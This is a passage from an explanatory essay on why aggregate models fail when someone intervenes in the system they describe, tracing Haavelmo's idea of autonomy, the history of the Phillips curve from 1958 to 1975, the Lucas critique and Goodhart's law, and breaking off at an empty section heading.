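# When aggregate models fail under intervention: macroeconomics, fisheries, ecosystems and descriptions of AI cognition

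## What an aggregate model leaves out, and how that can matter

An aggregate model describes a system of many parts with a few summary quantities. A central bank uses one when it reasons about millions of households and firms in terms of an inflation rate and an unemployment rate. A fisheries agency uses one when it manages a stock by its total weight. A less obvious example is explaining an AI system's behaviour by saying that "the model wants approval", since the remark stands in for billions of numbers inside a neural network. Aggregate models deliberately leave out the micro-level, which is the level of the parts themselves (the households, the fish, the units and weights of the network).

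There are good reasons to leave out this detail. Nobody can measure every household's income and habits each month, and a model that included them all would have so many parameters and such complicated results that its users might learn little from it. Aggregate models also often forecast well when a system carries on as before. But governments, fishing authorities and engineers also use them to decide how to intervene in a system, and an intervention can change the things the model omits. Economists, fisheries scientists and ecologists have all seen aggregate models that fit the data well mislead the people who acted on them. Researchers who study neural networks now have to ask whether their own summary descriptions have the same weakness.

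### Two groups, one average

Suppose an economy has two groups with equal incomes. The spenders spend 90% of any additional income, and the savers spend 10%. As long as the two groups' incomes rise and fall together, total spending changes by exactly half of any change in total income, so a 50% rule will fit decades of aggregate data without error.

Suppose that a government then gives 100 to the spenders alone. The rule predicts 50 of new spending, and the true figure is 90. Other policies produce other errors:

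| What the government does | Change in spending under the 50% rule | Actual change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 50 to each group | 50 | 50 |
| Gives 100 to the spenders | 50 | 90 |
| Gives 100 to the savers | 50 | 10 |
| Moves 100 from the savers to the spenders | 0 | 80 |

The algebra is short. Let ΔY be an addition to total income, ΔC the resulting change in spending, and s the share of the addition that goes to the spenders. Then

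ΔC = [0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)] ΔY = (0.1 + 0.8s) ΔY.

The bracket equals 0.5 only when s is one half. If both groups spent at the same rate m, the equation would reduce to ΔC = mΔY, so the aggregate rule would be exact for every transfer. It is also exact if the groups' shares of income never change, because s is then constant.

The government could not have detected the problem from the old data. While the two incomes move together, any pair of spending rates that averages 50% produces the same totals, whether the rates are 90% and 10%, 70% and 30%, or 50% and 50%. The error is easy to miss even after the transfer. If each group starts with an income of 1,000 and always spends the stated fraction of its income, total spending rises from 1,000 to 1,090, while the rule predicts 1,050. The rule underestimates the effect of the policy by nearly half, but it underestimates total spending by less than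 4%.

The economist Thomas Stoker argued in *Statistical Aggregation Analysis* (1979) that a regression of average consumption on average income will misdescribe how consumption depends on incomes unless people save in virtually the same way or the income distribution has a simple structure. The econometrician Yrjö Vartia is a little less critical of such regressions. The aggregate spending rate depends on how, and how much, the income distribution is changing, so estimates from national data are inaccurate and unreliable, but not altogether wrong.

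Real households differ less sharply than the spenders and the savers, but still enough to matter. In 2010 an official Italian survey asked people how much they would spend of an unexpected payment equal to a month's income. Jappelli and Pistaferri (2014), in *Fiscal Policy and MPC Heterogeneity*, found that the average answer was 48%, ranging from about 65% among the households with the least money at hand to about 30% among the richest. In *Fiscal policy and consumption*, a column for the research network CEPR, they simulated a debt-financed transfer of 1% of national disposable income to the poorest tenth of the population. If every household spent the average 48%, total consumption would rise by 0.62%. If each household instead spent the share it reported, consumption would rise by 0.82%, so the average rule misses about a quarter of the effect. Jappelli and Pistaferri regard their results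 as a likely upper bound, because the survey question was hypothetical and the simulation leaves out any effect on asset prices or on how much people work.

An aggregate model can forecast well even when the conditions for exact aggregation fail. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) compared equations for total employment in the United Kingdom with separate equations for forty industries. They firmly rejected "perfect aggregation", the hypothesis that adding up the industries loses nothing. Within manufacturing, the aggregate equation still predicted total employment slightly better than the separate equations did, but across all industries the separate equations predicted much better. The comparison tested prediction, so it doesn't show which equations would better estimate the effect of subsidising one industry.

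### Why a good fit is weak evidence about an intervention

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo worked out much of the logic in his 1944 doctoral thesis. According to his Nobel Prize biography, the thesis showed that many earlier statistical methods gave misleading results, partly because they did not sufficiently account for the many economic relations that operate at once.

In that thesis, *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo separated two meanings of "influence". Suppose an outcome y is a function f of factors x₁ to xₙ. The potential influence of one factor is how much y would change if that factor moved and the others stayed fixed. Its factual influence is the part of the variation in y, in a particular set of data, that its movements account for. A factor can have a large potential influence but no factual influence because it did not move while the data were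 being collected. The division of income in the two-group economy is such a factor.

The distinction helps interpret evidence that seems to favour ignoring composition, meaning how an aggregate total is divided among unlike parts. In *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption*, Debortoli and Galí (2025) found that past consumption growth, income growth and interest rates together accounted for 23.7% of the variance in quarterly US consumption growth from 1976 to 2019. Adding measures of the distribution of income and wealth raised the figure only to 25.6%, a gain that chance could easily produce. They conclude that a model can drop the detailed distribution as long as it keeps a group of households who spend their income as it arrives. By their estimate, such households account for about a third of consumption, so the data do not support a model with a single typical household either.

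This is good evidence that the finer details of the distribution had little influence during four decades of ordinary ups and downs. A finance ministry can learn much less from it about a large transfer to the poor, because such a transfer changes the distribution in a way that those ups and downs may not have.

### Autonomy

Haavelmo called the property that a policymaker needs in a relation "autonomy", a term he borrowed from a 1938 paper by the economist Ragnar Frisch. His thesis explains it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road give a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. The relation may be all that a driver needs, but it holds only while many other things about the car stay the same. It may break down as soon as any working part changes, and someone who knows only this relation cannot work out the new one. It therefore has very little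 autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous because they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens to the rest.

Under the formal definition, a relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures an economy could conceivably have. Haavelmo called a relation that combines several others "confluent", and it can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines. Later economists call a relation "structural" if it keeps its form and parameter values under a stated intervention.

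One of the thesis's examples shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. Let I be investment, S saving, P the price level and r the interest rate that banks charge. Let r* be the "normal" rate, at which investment equals saving. With h, k and c as positive constants, a simplified version of Haavelmo's model runs:

- I − S = −h(r − r*): a rate below normal pushes investment above saving.
- dP/dt = k(I − S): prices rise when investment exceeds saving.
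- dr/dt = c(I − S): banks raise their rate when investment exceeds saving.

The last two equations together give dP/dt = (k/c) dr/dt. While the banks keep to their habit, prices rise and fall with interest rates, and the correlation is perfect. A government that mistook this correlation for a causal effect would raise interest rates to raise prices. But under the first two equations, holding the rate above normal makes prices fall. The correlation depended on how the banks were setting the rate, and a new interest-rate policy replaces that habit.

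Haavelmo added that no formal procedure can pick out the right equation from the data alone. The choice requires knowledge of the mechanism, and he wrote that finding autonomous relations "is an art". Fuhrer (1995), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, traced the essence of the Lucas critique to this work. The critique is the best-known later warning against judging new economic policies by relations estimated under old ones.

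### Intervention and distribution shift

An intervention is a deliberate change to part of a system. A distribution shift is a change in conditions, intended or not, that takes a system outside the range in which the model was fitted or tested. In Haavelmo's car example, replacing the engine is an intervention. Haavelmo mentions only changes to the car, but driving the unmodified car from the flat test road up a steep hill would be a distribution shift. The old relation between throttle and speed gives the wrong speed in both cases.

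Pressing the throttle is also an intervention, and the relation still holds under it. Whether a model holds under intervention therefore depends on the intervention. An intervention can also cause a distribution shift, as when a driver pushes the pedal further than any test did. But a model can fail under an intervention even when the aggregates show no visible shift. The transfer of 100 to the spenders may leave total income well inside its historical range, and the 50% rule still fails.

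Haavelmo made a closely related distinction between a relation's autonomy, which concerns changes that might happen, and its persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. A relation with little autonomy can therefore last for decades if nothing disturbs the arrangements behind it, but its long record is then almost no evidence of what will happen when someone does disturb them.

### Four ways of failing

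Aggregate models fail in at least four ways. Dividing the total among more groups, the natural fix in the two-group economy, mainly helps with one of them.

The parts of a system may change their behaviour in response to an intervention. Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025), in *Five Facts about MPCs*, gave about a thousand French adults €300 each on debit cards and randomly assigned the type of card. Within a month, people whose card had no time limit raised their total spending by 23% of the money, compared with 61% for people whose card expired after three weeks. Because the cards were assigned at random, differences between the recipients are unlikely to explain the gap. The deadline also didn't force most people to spend more, because €300 is well below what most households spend in three weeks, and they could have used the card for their normal shopping. Their spending rate depended on the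 form of the gift, so a rate measured with one kind of transfer could be badly wrong for another.

The composition may change, and in the transfer to the spenders this alone makes the 50% rule fail. Nobody alters their habits, total income stays within its usual range, and the government measures it correctly, but the new money is not divided as the old money was.

The system may leave the range in which the relation was a fair approximation. In an example from Haavelmo's thesis, demand for a good depends on its price divided by the general cost of living, and a straight-line formula approximates that ratio. The price and the cost of living both start at 1. If the cost of living rises by 5% and the good's price doesn't change, the true ratio is 0.952 and the formula gives 0.95. If the cost of living doubles instead, the true ratio is 0.5, but the formula gives zero, which would mean the good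 was free.

Finally, the measured index may stop tracking the quantity it stands for. Fuhrer notes that the unemployment rate may work in inflation equations because it is a proxy for how tight markets are more generally. If discouraged workers stop looking for jobs, they are no longer counted as unemployed, so the rate falls even though employers want no more labour than before.

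## The inflation-unemployment trade-off in policy models, 1958 to 1975

The Phillips curve is a downward-sloping relation between unemployment and the growth of wages or prices. During the 1960s it became part of the large statistical models that the US government and central bank used to forecast the economy. Those models used a single unemployment rate to represent millions of separate pay bargains. The original curve also left out how workers and employers expected prices to change, which proved to be an important omission.

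### Phillips's curve

A. W. Phillips was an economist at the London School of Economics. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, compared British wage growth with unemployment in each year from 1861 to 1913. He reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, but that workers resist pay cuts even when many are. The curve should therefore be steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment. He sorted the years into six groups by unemployment rate and averaged each group, so that the effects of rising and falling unemployment would tend to cancel out. The curve he fitted to the six averages was

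y = 9.638x^(−1.394) − 0.900,

where y is the percentage growth of wages in a year and x is the percentage of workers unemployed. At 1% unemployment wages grow by 8.7%, and at about 5.5% they don't grow at all. If productivity rises by 2% a year, firms can pay 2% more without raising prices, so Phillips put the unemployment rate that would keep prices stable at a little under 2.5%.

Phillips's curve also fit years that he had not used to draw it. Unemployment averaged 10.94% from 1925 to 1929. At that rate the curve implied that wages would fall by 0.56% a year, and they fell by 0.60%. With a seven-month delay added, the curve gave wage growth of 6.8%, 8.0% and 5.2% for 1955, 1956 and 1957. The actual figures were 6.9%, 7.9% and 5.4%. In 1951, however, wages rose by 10.5%, twice what the curve implied. Phillips attributed this to soaring import prices, and he thought that the cost of living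 had a separate effect on wages only at such times. He called his conclusions tentative.

This impressive record comes from particular conditions. King (2008) points out in *The Phillips Curve and U.S. Macroeconomic Policy* that Britain was on the gold standard in the years used to estimate the original curve, which limited how far prices could rise or fall. Workers therefore had little reason to expect lasting inflation. In Haavelmo's terms, expected inflation could have had a large potential influence on wages but almost no factual influence in Phillips's data.

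### The American version

In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow (1960) looked for a similar curve in the United States. They plotted wage growth in manufacturing against unemployment and at first saw "points all over the place". After they excluded the 1930s and the early years of the First World War, they found that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was lower, but the relation seemed to have shifted upward in the 1940s and 1950s.

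They then drew a curve for price inflation and estimated from it that stable prices would require about 5.5% unemployment, and that 3% unemployment would come with inflation of about 4.5% a year. They called these figures guesses, but in the chart's caption they described the curve as a "menu of choice".

Hoover (2014), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, worked out how Samuelson and Solow probably drew their curve. They took the wage growth that seemed typical at a given unemployment rate and subtracted 2.5 percentage points for productivity growth, without running a regression. Since the Second World War, for instance, wages had tended to grow by 2 to 3% a year when unemployment was 5 to 6%, which implies roughly stable prices. They also judged that wages would stop rising at 8% unemployment, which implies prices falling by 2.5% a year. Hoover found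 that a smooth curve through three points derived this way matches the published one as closely as an ordinary ruler can measure.

The caption described the curve as a rough estimate from the last 25 years of American data. De Long (1997), in *America's Peacetime Inflation*, objects that a regression of wage growth on unemployment over those 25 years has no slope. Hoover's reconstruction largely answers this, because Samuelson and Solow had explained why they thought the Depression years were a special case. De Long's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the United States had not seen unemployment as low as 3% in peacetime, so one end of the supposed menu lay outside the relevant experience.

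Samuelson and Solow warned that their chart described only the next few years, and that what the government did in those years might shift the curve. A period of weak demand could improve the later trade-off by lowering people's expectations of wage growth, or worsen it by leaving more people unemployable. They also doubted that aggregate data could show why prices were rising. Strong demand might be raising the price of machinery while unions and companies with market power raised the price of steel, and a national price index would not separate the two causes.

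### How forecasting models made the trade-off permanent

The forecasting models of the 1960s went further than the 1960 chart. They contained a block of equations in which wages depended on unemployment and past inflation, and prices depended on wages. A stripped-down version is

w = f(u) + απᵉ and π = w − g.

Here w is wage growth, u is unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and g is productivity growth. The function f(u) gives the wage growth that unemployment would produce if people expected stable prices, and α is the fraction of expected inflation that passes into wages. Since nobody could observe expectations directly, economists usually estimated them as a weighted average of past inflation.

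If inflation stays at one rate for long enough, people come to expect it, so πᵉ equals π. Substituting this into the two equations gives

π = (f(u) − g) / (1 − α).

As long as α is below one, each unemployment rate has its own steady inflation rate, so a government can hold unemployment down permanently by accepting a limited amount of extra inflation. With α at one half, the lasting effect on inflation is twice the immediate effect. If α equals one, inflation can be steady only at the unemployment rate where f(u) equals g, so there is no permanent trade-off.

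Much therefore depended on one number, which Solow in 1969 and Robert Gordon in 1970 estimated to be above zero but significantly below one, as King recounts. At a Federal Reserve conference in 1970, economists compared the long-run trade-offs in three leading models, including the Fed's own, built with MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. On average, cutting unemployment from 6% to 3.5% raised steady inflation from about 1% to 4.5%. In another study for the conference, which used the Fed's model, permanently raising unemployment from 4% to 5% reduced inflation from 3.4% to 2.7% after one year, 2.2% after three and 1.9% after five.

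### The argument that the curve would shift

Two economists had already argued in 1967, when US inflation was only about 3%, that there was no permanent trade-off.

Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, assumed that the curve shifts upward by the full amount of expected inflation, which is equivalent to setting α to one. Workers and employers care about what wages will buy, so if everyone expects prices to rise by 4.5%, wages must rise by an extra 4.5% to keep their value.

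Samuelson and Solow's numbers illustrate the consequence. Suppose their curve holds while people expect stable prices, and the government keeps unemployment at 3%. Inflation is 4.5% at first. Once people expect 4.5%, inflation rises to 9% at the same unemployment rate, and once they expect 9%, it rises to 13.5%. If the government then lets unemployment return to 5.5%, inflation stays at the rate people have come to expect instead of returning to zero. Phelps concluded that a government could raise employment temporarily, but that inflation would be permanently higher as a result.

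He also argued that the curve had looked stable because earlier studies had probably averaged several curves, each for a different expected inflation rate, over a period when expectations had moved very little. He added that if the shift were only partial, a long-run trade-off would remain, but it would be worse than the short-run one.

Milton Friedman reached the same conclusion in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. In his account, faster money growth leads firms to offer higher money wages. Workers mistake these for higher real wages and take more jobs, so unemployment falls below what he called the natural rate. Unemployment rises again as workers realise that prices are going up too. In *Friedman 1968 at 50*, Cochrane (2018) quotes Friedman's conclusion that the authorities could hold unemployment at 3% "only by accelerating inflation". According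 to Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, economists at first accepted only that the Phillips curve would shift part of the way.

### What happened from 1965 to 1975

The table gives official annual averages for US unemployment and consumer price inflation. The last column shows the inflation that Samuelson and Solow's curve implied at each year's unemployment rate. These values come from a curve through the three points that Hoover identified, approximately π = 46.55u^(−0.2155) − 32.23.

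| Year | Unemployment (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Inflation implied by the 1960 curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| 1972 | 5.6 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| 1973 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.0 | −0.1 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 | −2.9 |

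In each of the three years to the end of 1967, the curve predicted inflation to within half a percentage point. By 1971 unemployment was above the level that Samuelson and Solow had associated with stable prices, yet inflation was over 4%. In 1975 the curve implied falling prices, but prices rose by 9.1%. Samuelson and Solow had offered the curve only as a guide to the next few years, so the later errors are mainly evidence against treating it as permanent.

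Expectations can account for part of the failure. If people expected the previous year's inflation to continue, adding that figure to the last column gives 6.3% for 1970 and 5.2% for 1971, much closer to the actual rates than the original curve. But the same method gives 5.6% for 1967, which is far too high, so expectations probably responded slowly at first. For 1974 it gives 6.1%, little more than half the actual rate, and many economists attribute much of that year's inflation to oil and food prices. The figure for 1972 is also hard to interpret, because the Nixon administration had imposed wage and price controls in August 1971.

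The evidence for a permanent trade-off in the forecasting models also weakened. King reports that estimates of α drifted towards one as data from the 1970s came in. *Econometrics of Inflation, 1965–1974*, a review published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, called it odd that the subject seemed to need serious rethinking so soon after the 1970 conference.

### Did governments choose from the menu?

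In the usual account, the Phillips curve broke down because governments used it to set policy. Humphrey (1986) writes that it began to fail as soon as policymakers tried to exploit it by trading higher inflation for lower unemployment. King says that within a decade of Phillips's article, a fairly stable long-run trade-off was firmly built into policy analysis.

Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, examined how economists of the 1960s cited Samuelson and Solow's paper. Many took it to show that full employment and stable prices were incompatible, which they saw as an unwelcome dilemma. Others cited it as evidence that the US curve was unstable. Forder found no author before about 1968 who had concluded from it that inflation was beneficial, and the first clear claims that it had popularised the idea of an exploitable trade-off date from 1977. In a later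 paper, Forder adds that hardly anyone in the 1960s thought inflation could lower unemployment for long, and that the argument about expectations was commonplace before Friedman's address.

Schwarzer (2013), in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the "Menu of Choice"*, takes a middle position. The economists who discussed Samuelson and Solow's paper at the 1959 conference all seem to have understood it as offering a trade-off. One of them, Abba Lerner, already warned that inflation would have to run "faster and faster" to keep output at the same level. Decades later, Solow conceded that the paper's qualifications were easy to overlook, which left readers with the impression of a real menu. But Schwarzer argues that Samuelson and Solow saw inflation as an unwelcome by-product of high demand and did not propose it as a way to create jobs.

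The government's own record is mixed. According to King, the president's 1969 economic report plotted inflation against unemployment but drew no curve, and blamed the recent inflation on a wage-price spiral. Yet in April 1969 Arthur Okun, who had just stepped down as the president's chief economic adviser, suggested aiming for 4% unemployment and 2% inflation. De Long notes that the country had beaten both figures in only one year since the war. The target lay almost exactly on the 1960 curve, which gives 2.3% inflation at 4% unemployment, but actual inflation was by then well above the curve. Forder points out that two years later Okun published a paper denying that such steady inflation was possible.

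If Humphrey is right, the case is a clear example of an intervention destroying the relation that justified it. If Forder is right, inflation rose mostly for other reasons, such as the government's reluctance to restrain demand during the Vietnam War, and the curve failed under a distribution shift that did not result from policies based on it. Forder's survey makes it hard to believe that Samuelson and Solow persuaded governments to accept higher inflation. It has much less bearing on the forecasting models, which did contain a permanent trade-off in 1970. Anyone who used them to estimate how much inflation would accompany lasting low unemployment got a definite and tolerable figure, which the experience of the next five years discredited.

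## The Lucas critique and the replies to it, 1976 to the 1990s

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the macroeconomic models were well designed for short-term forecasting, but that their simulations could provide "no useful information" about the actual effects of alternative policies. He thought that re-estimating the models' equations with newer data would not make them fit for judging policy.

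Lucas finished the essay in April 1973, according to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017), a history of the debate. The first oil shock came six months later, so his case did not rely on the large forecasting errors of 1974 and 1975. His argument applies even to a model whose equations are exactly right until the policy changes.

### Parameters that move with the policy

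Lucas began with the framework that economists used to advise governments:

next state = F(present state, policy, parameters, random shock).

The state is a list of quantities such as output, unemployment and prices, and policy covers settings such as tax rates. Economists choose the form of F, estimate the parameters from past data, and calculate how the economy would develop under different policies. They obtained the long-run trade-offs of 1970 by running a model under a range of policies and plotting the resulting average inflation and unemployment.

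Such a comparison means something only if the parameters stay the same whichever policy the government follows. Lucas saw no reason to expect that. F summarises people's decisions about how much to spend, invest and produce, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect. If their expectations take any account of how the government behaves, a new policy rule will change the decisions, and the parameters with them. The framework should therefore read

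next state = F(present state, policy, parameters(policy rule), random shock).

A model estimated under the old rule includes the direct effect of the new policy settings but leaves out the change in the parameters.

Haavelmo had made the general point three decades earlier, and Lucas wrote that little in his essay was new. He added worked cases in which one can calculate how the parameters change. The calculation requires a theory of expectations, and he used "rational expectations", a hypothesis that the economist John Muth had named in 1961. It assumes that people base their decisions on the true probabilities, given the information they have. People can still be badly wrong under this hypothesis, but not in ways they could have foreseen.

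### Good forecasts from a drifting model

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. If their parameters really were fixed, this would be strong evidence for them, because small short-term errors would mean that the random shocks were small, and long simulations would then be reliable too.

But forecasters did not treat the parameters as fixed. They frequently refitted their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, although more observations always sharpen the estimate of a fixed number. If an equation had recently predicted too much, they lowered its intercept by the average error before making the next forecast. Lucas credited these adjustments with making the published forecasts of the Wharton model, a large model from the University of Pennsylvania, better than forecasts from its equations alone.

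These practices make sense if the parameters wander. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which each parameter equals its previous value plus a random step. Suppose the intercept of an inflation equation takes steps with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points a quarter. This hardly affects a forecast for the next quarter, but after 100 quarters the standard deviation of the intercept's total change is 2 points (0.2 × √100), and it keeps growing. A forecaster who continually re-estimates the intercept can therefore make very good short-term forecasts, even though a long simulation from the same equation is worth little.

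Lucas believed that some of the drift came from people adapting to changes in their environment, though he accepted that other causes, such as new technology, could also produce it. The forecasters' habits are therefore only weak evidence for his explanation. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that a good forecasting record does not show that a model's policy simulations are reliable.

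### How sellers' mistakes can produce a Phillips curve

In his Phillips curve example, Lucas imagined an economy with many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. A seller gains by producing more if their own price has risen relative to others, but not if all prices have risen together, so they have to guess which has happened.

Measure prices in logarithms, so that differences are approximately percentages. Let pᵢ be the price in market i, p the general price level, and p̄ the level that people expected on the basis of past information. The general level varies around p̄ with variance σ², and each market's relative price varies around zero with variance τ². A seller's best estimate of the general level is then

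(1 − θ)pᵢ + θp̄, where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

When their own price is higher than expected, sellers attribute a share θ of the surprise to their own market and the rest to general inflation. Suppose they raise output by β per cent for each 1% by which they believe their relative price has risen. Output in market i is then above normal by θβ(pᵢ − p̄). Averaged over many markets, the relative price changes cancel out, which leaves

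output gap = θβ(π − πᵉ),

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation.

For example, suppose θ is 0.8, β is 1 and expected inflation is 2%. A seller whose price rises by 6%, 4 percentage points more than expected, attributes 3.2 of those points to their own market and produces 3.2% more. If general inflation is 6%, the average seller makes this mistake, and total output is 3.2% above trend.

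An economist with data from a period when people expected 2% inflation would find that the output gap equals 0.8π − 1.6. The fit could be excellent, and the equation implies that 6% inflation will keep output 3.2% above trend. Once people expect 6%, however, the correct intercept falls from −1.6 to −4.8, and the output gap at 6% inflation is zero. The economist could not have predicted this change from the old data alone, because expected inflation was constant and its effect was included in the intercept.

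So far this is the argument of Phelps and Friedman with an explicit account of the sellers' mistake. Lucas also showed that the slope depends on policy. A θ of 0.8 could come from relative prices with a standard deviation of 2 points and a general price level with a standard deviation of 1. If erratic policy makes the general level less predictable, sellers will attribute more of any surprise to inflation:

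| Standard deviation of the general price level (points) | θ | Output gain from 4 points of unexpected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

A government that tries to exploit the curve with frequent surprises will therefore flatten it.

Economists had tested for a permanent trade-off by adding past inflation to the output equation and summing the coefficients on current and past inflation. Lucas used the same model to question this test. If each period's inflation equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous period's inflation, plus a random shock, people who forecast well will give past inflation a weight of ρ, and the coefficients will sum to θβ(1 − ρ). When ρ is one half, the sum is 0.4, so the test would imply that each extra point of inflation permanently raises output by 0.4%. The long-run effect is still zero, because people would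 learn to expect the higher inflation if policy made it permanent.

This could explain why Solow and Gordon estimated α, the fraction of expected inflation that passes into wages, to be below one. Even if wages fully reflected expected inflation, an equation that used past inflation in place of expectations would give an α of about one half when ρ was one half. The estimate would rise towards one if inflation became more persistent. Estimates of α did rise in the 1970s, as Lucas's theory implies they would, although a gradual loss of confidence in stable prices could have had the same effect.

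Dividing the economy more finely would repair the 50% rule in the two-group economy, but it would not help here. Lucas's markets are all alike, so if each market had its own equation, every equation would have the same slope, θβ, and would fail when expectations changed.

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

The critique also applies when a policy achieves more than a model predicts. In another of Lucas's examples, the standard method greatly underestimates the effect.

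An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes with equations that treated each change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy equipment before it ends.

Suppose a machine costs 100, the credit is 10%, the cost of capital is 14% a year and machines lose 15% of their value each year through wear. Without a credit, a firm that buys a machine has spent 114 by the end of the year, including the cost of capital, and has a machine worth 85, so a year's use has cost it 29. A permanent credit cuts the price to 90 both now and next year, which reduces the cost of a year's use by a tenth, to 26.1.

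If the credit will end after a year, the firm still pays 90 for the machine, or 102.6 including the cost of capital. What remains of the machine after that year is worth 85, because a new one will cost the full 100 again, so the year's use costs only 17.6. Expectations also matter when there is no credit. If firms think one may return, they hesitate to buy, because its return would reduce the value of the machines they already own.

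| What firms expect | Cost without the credit | Cost with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is permanent once it starts, and firms do not expect it before then | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| The credit lasts one year and returns after five years on average | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| The credit lasts one year and returns after one year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of capital firms want changes in proportion to this cost. The effect is therefore about 7 times what the standard method predicts in the extreme case in the last row, and about 4.5 times in the more realistic case above it. The tax on profits, which the table ignores, doesn't change these ratios. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that a better treatment of delays would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. Both ratios are calculated from assumed behaviour rather than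 from data on what firms did.

His remaining example concerns consumption. Households that base their spending on long-run income will respond immediately to an announced permanent increase in income. An equation that estimates long-run income from past income will instead predict a response spread over several years. If households discount the future by 5% a year, and the weight on past income falls by 30% for each year further back, the equation predicts only about a third of the true effect in the first year.

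Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a stable, well-understood policy rule, because people and economists would then share a view of what the government was going to do. He doubted that any conceivable model could predict responses to a series of unannounced decisions. Predicting the response even to the American tax credit of 1962 would require knowing what rule firms thought lay behind it, which might be impossible because the policy was new. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

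The critique requires only that people's expectations respond to policy, because any such response will move the parameters. The stronger hypothesis of rational expectations is needed to calculate how far they will move. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, accepted that people don't keep making systematic errors indefinitely, but called it "ridiculous" to suppose that everyone knows the true model of the economy. He thought that people learn largely from one another, which can produce sudden swings in behaviour. In that case a policy change may well alter the parameters, but not by the amounts Lucas's formulas give.

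### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart had made a related observation while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relation to national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many relations between money and income had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any relation found in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control.

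He meant this as a joke, based on limited observation and no underlying theory. If a bank picks the measure with the best of several noisy records, luck will have contributed to that record, so the relation will probably look worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour. But luck alone would only bring the chosen measure back towards the others, not make it the worst.

A 1985 study of several developed economies by Andersen gives Goodhart some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports Andersen's finding that in each country the targeted measure of money had a different relation to the economy from the untargeted ones. According to the paper, this suggests that people responded differently to a measure once it was a target.

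Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, since a new method of control gives people a reason to change their behaviour. He considers it more general because it also covers the authorities who set the targets. They want to show that they have met them, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how much a relation will weaken or which relations will survive. Lucas's examples do, but they require much stronger assumptions about behaviour.

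### The Keynesian replies

Most of the Keynesian economists who built the forecasting models accepted Lucas's logic. Goutsmedt and colleagues quote Franco Modigliani, who helped build the Federal Reserve's model, as agreeing that policy can change the structure of the economy. His objection was "not one of principles, but of applications". Edmond Malinvaud thought that people consider a policy change only when it affects them directly, and complained that Lucas's small illustrative models showed only a possibility.

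Stanley Fischer, then at MIT, wrote that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support. Lucas replied in a 1981 letter that there was "a mountain of evidence", and Fischer answered that this evidence consisted of examples, not empirical demonstrations. In a later letter, Lucas separated two questions that the dispute had conflated: whether unstable parameters were a serious problem for policy evaluation, and whether they were the main cause of the forecasting errors of the 1970s.

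On the second question, the Keynesians had a strong rival explanation. They had largely neglected energy and food in their models, and the prices of both jumped in 1973 and 1974. Lawrence Klein, who led the work on the Wharton model, found that a change in government spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment in its simulations, while a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein used another large commercial model to simulate changes in energy prices, farm prices, monetary policy, the exchange rate, price controls and fiscal policy. Only the energy shock reproduced the combined rise in inflation and unemployment between 1969 and 1974.

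These simulations are good evidence that an oil shock could have caused much of the trouble without any change in people's behaviour. They cannot show that behaviour stayed the same, because the models hold it fixed. Oil also cannot explain why inflation was already far above Samuelson and Solow's curve in 1970 and 1971.

To account for the earlier period, Fischer and Alan Blinder accepted Phelps and Friedman's point that a Phillips curve needs a term for expected inflation. Blinder argued that the major models fitted the 1970s fairly accurately once they included this term and supply shocks. He and Fischer still disagreed with Lucas about whether a change of policy had altered how people formed their expectations.

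### Tests on American inflation

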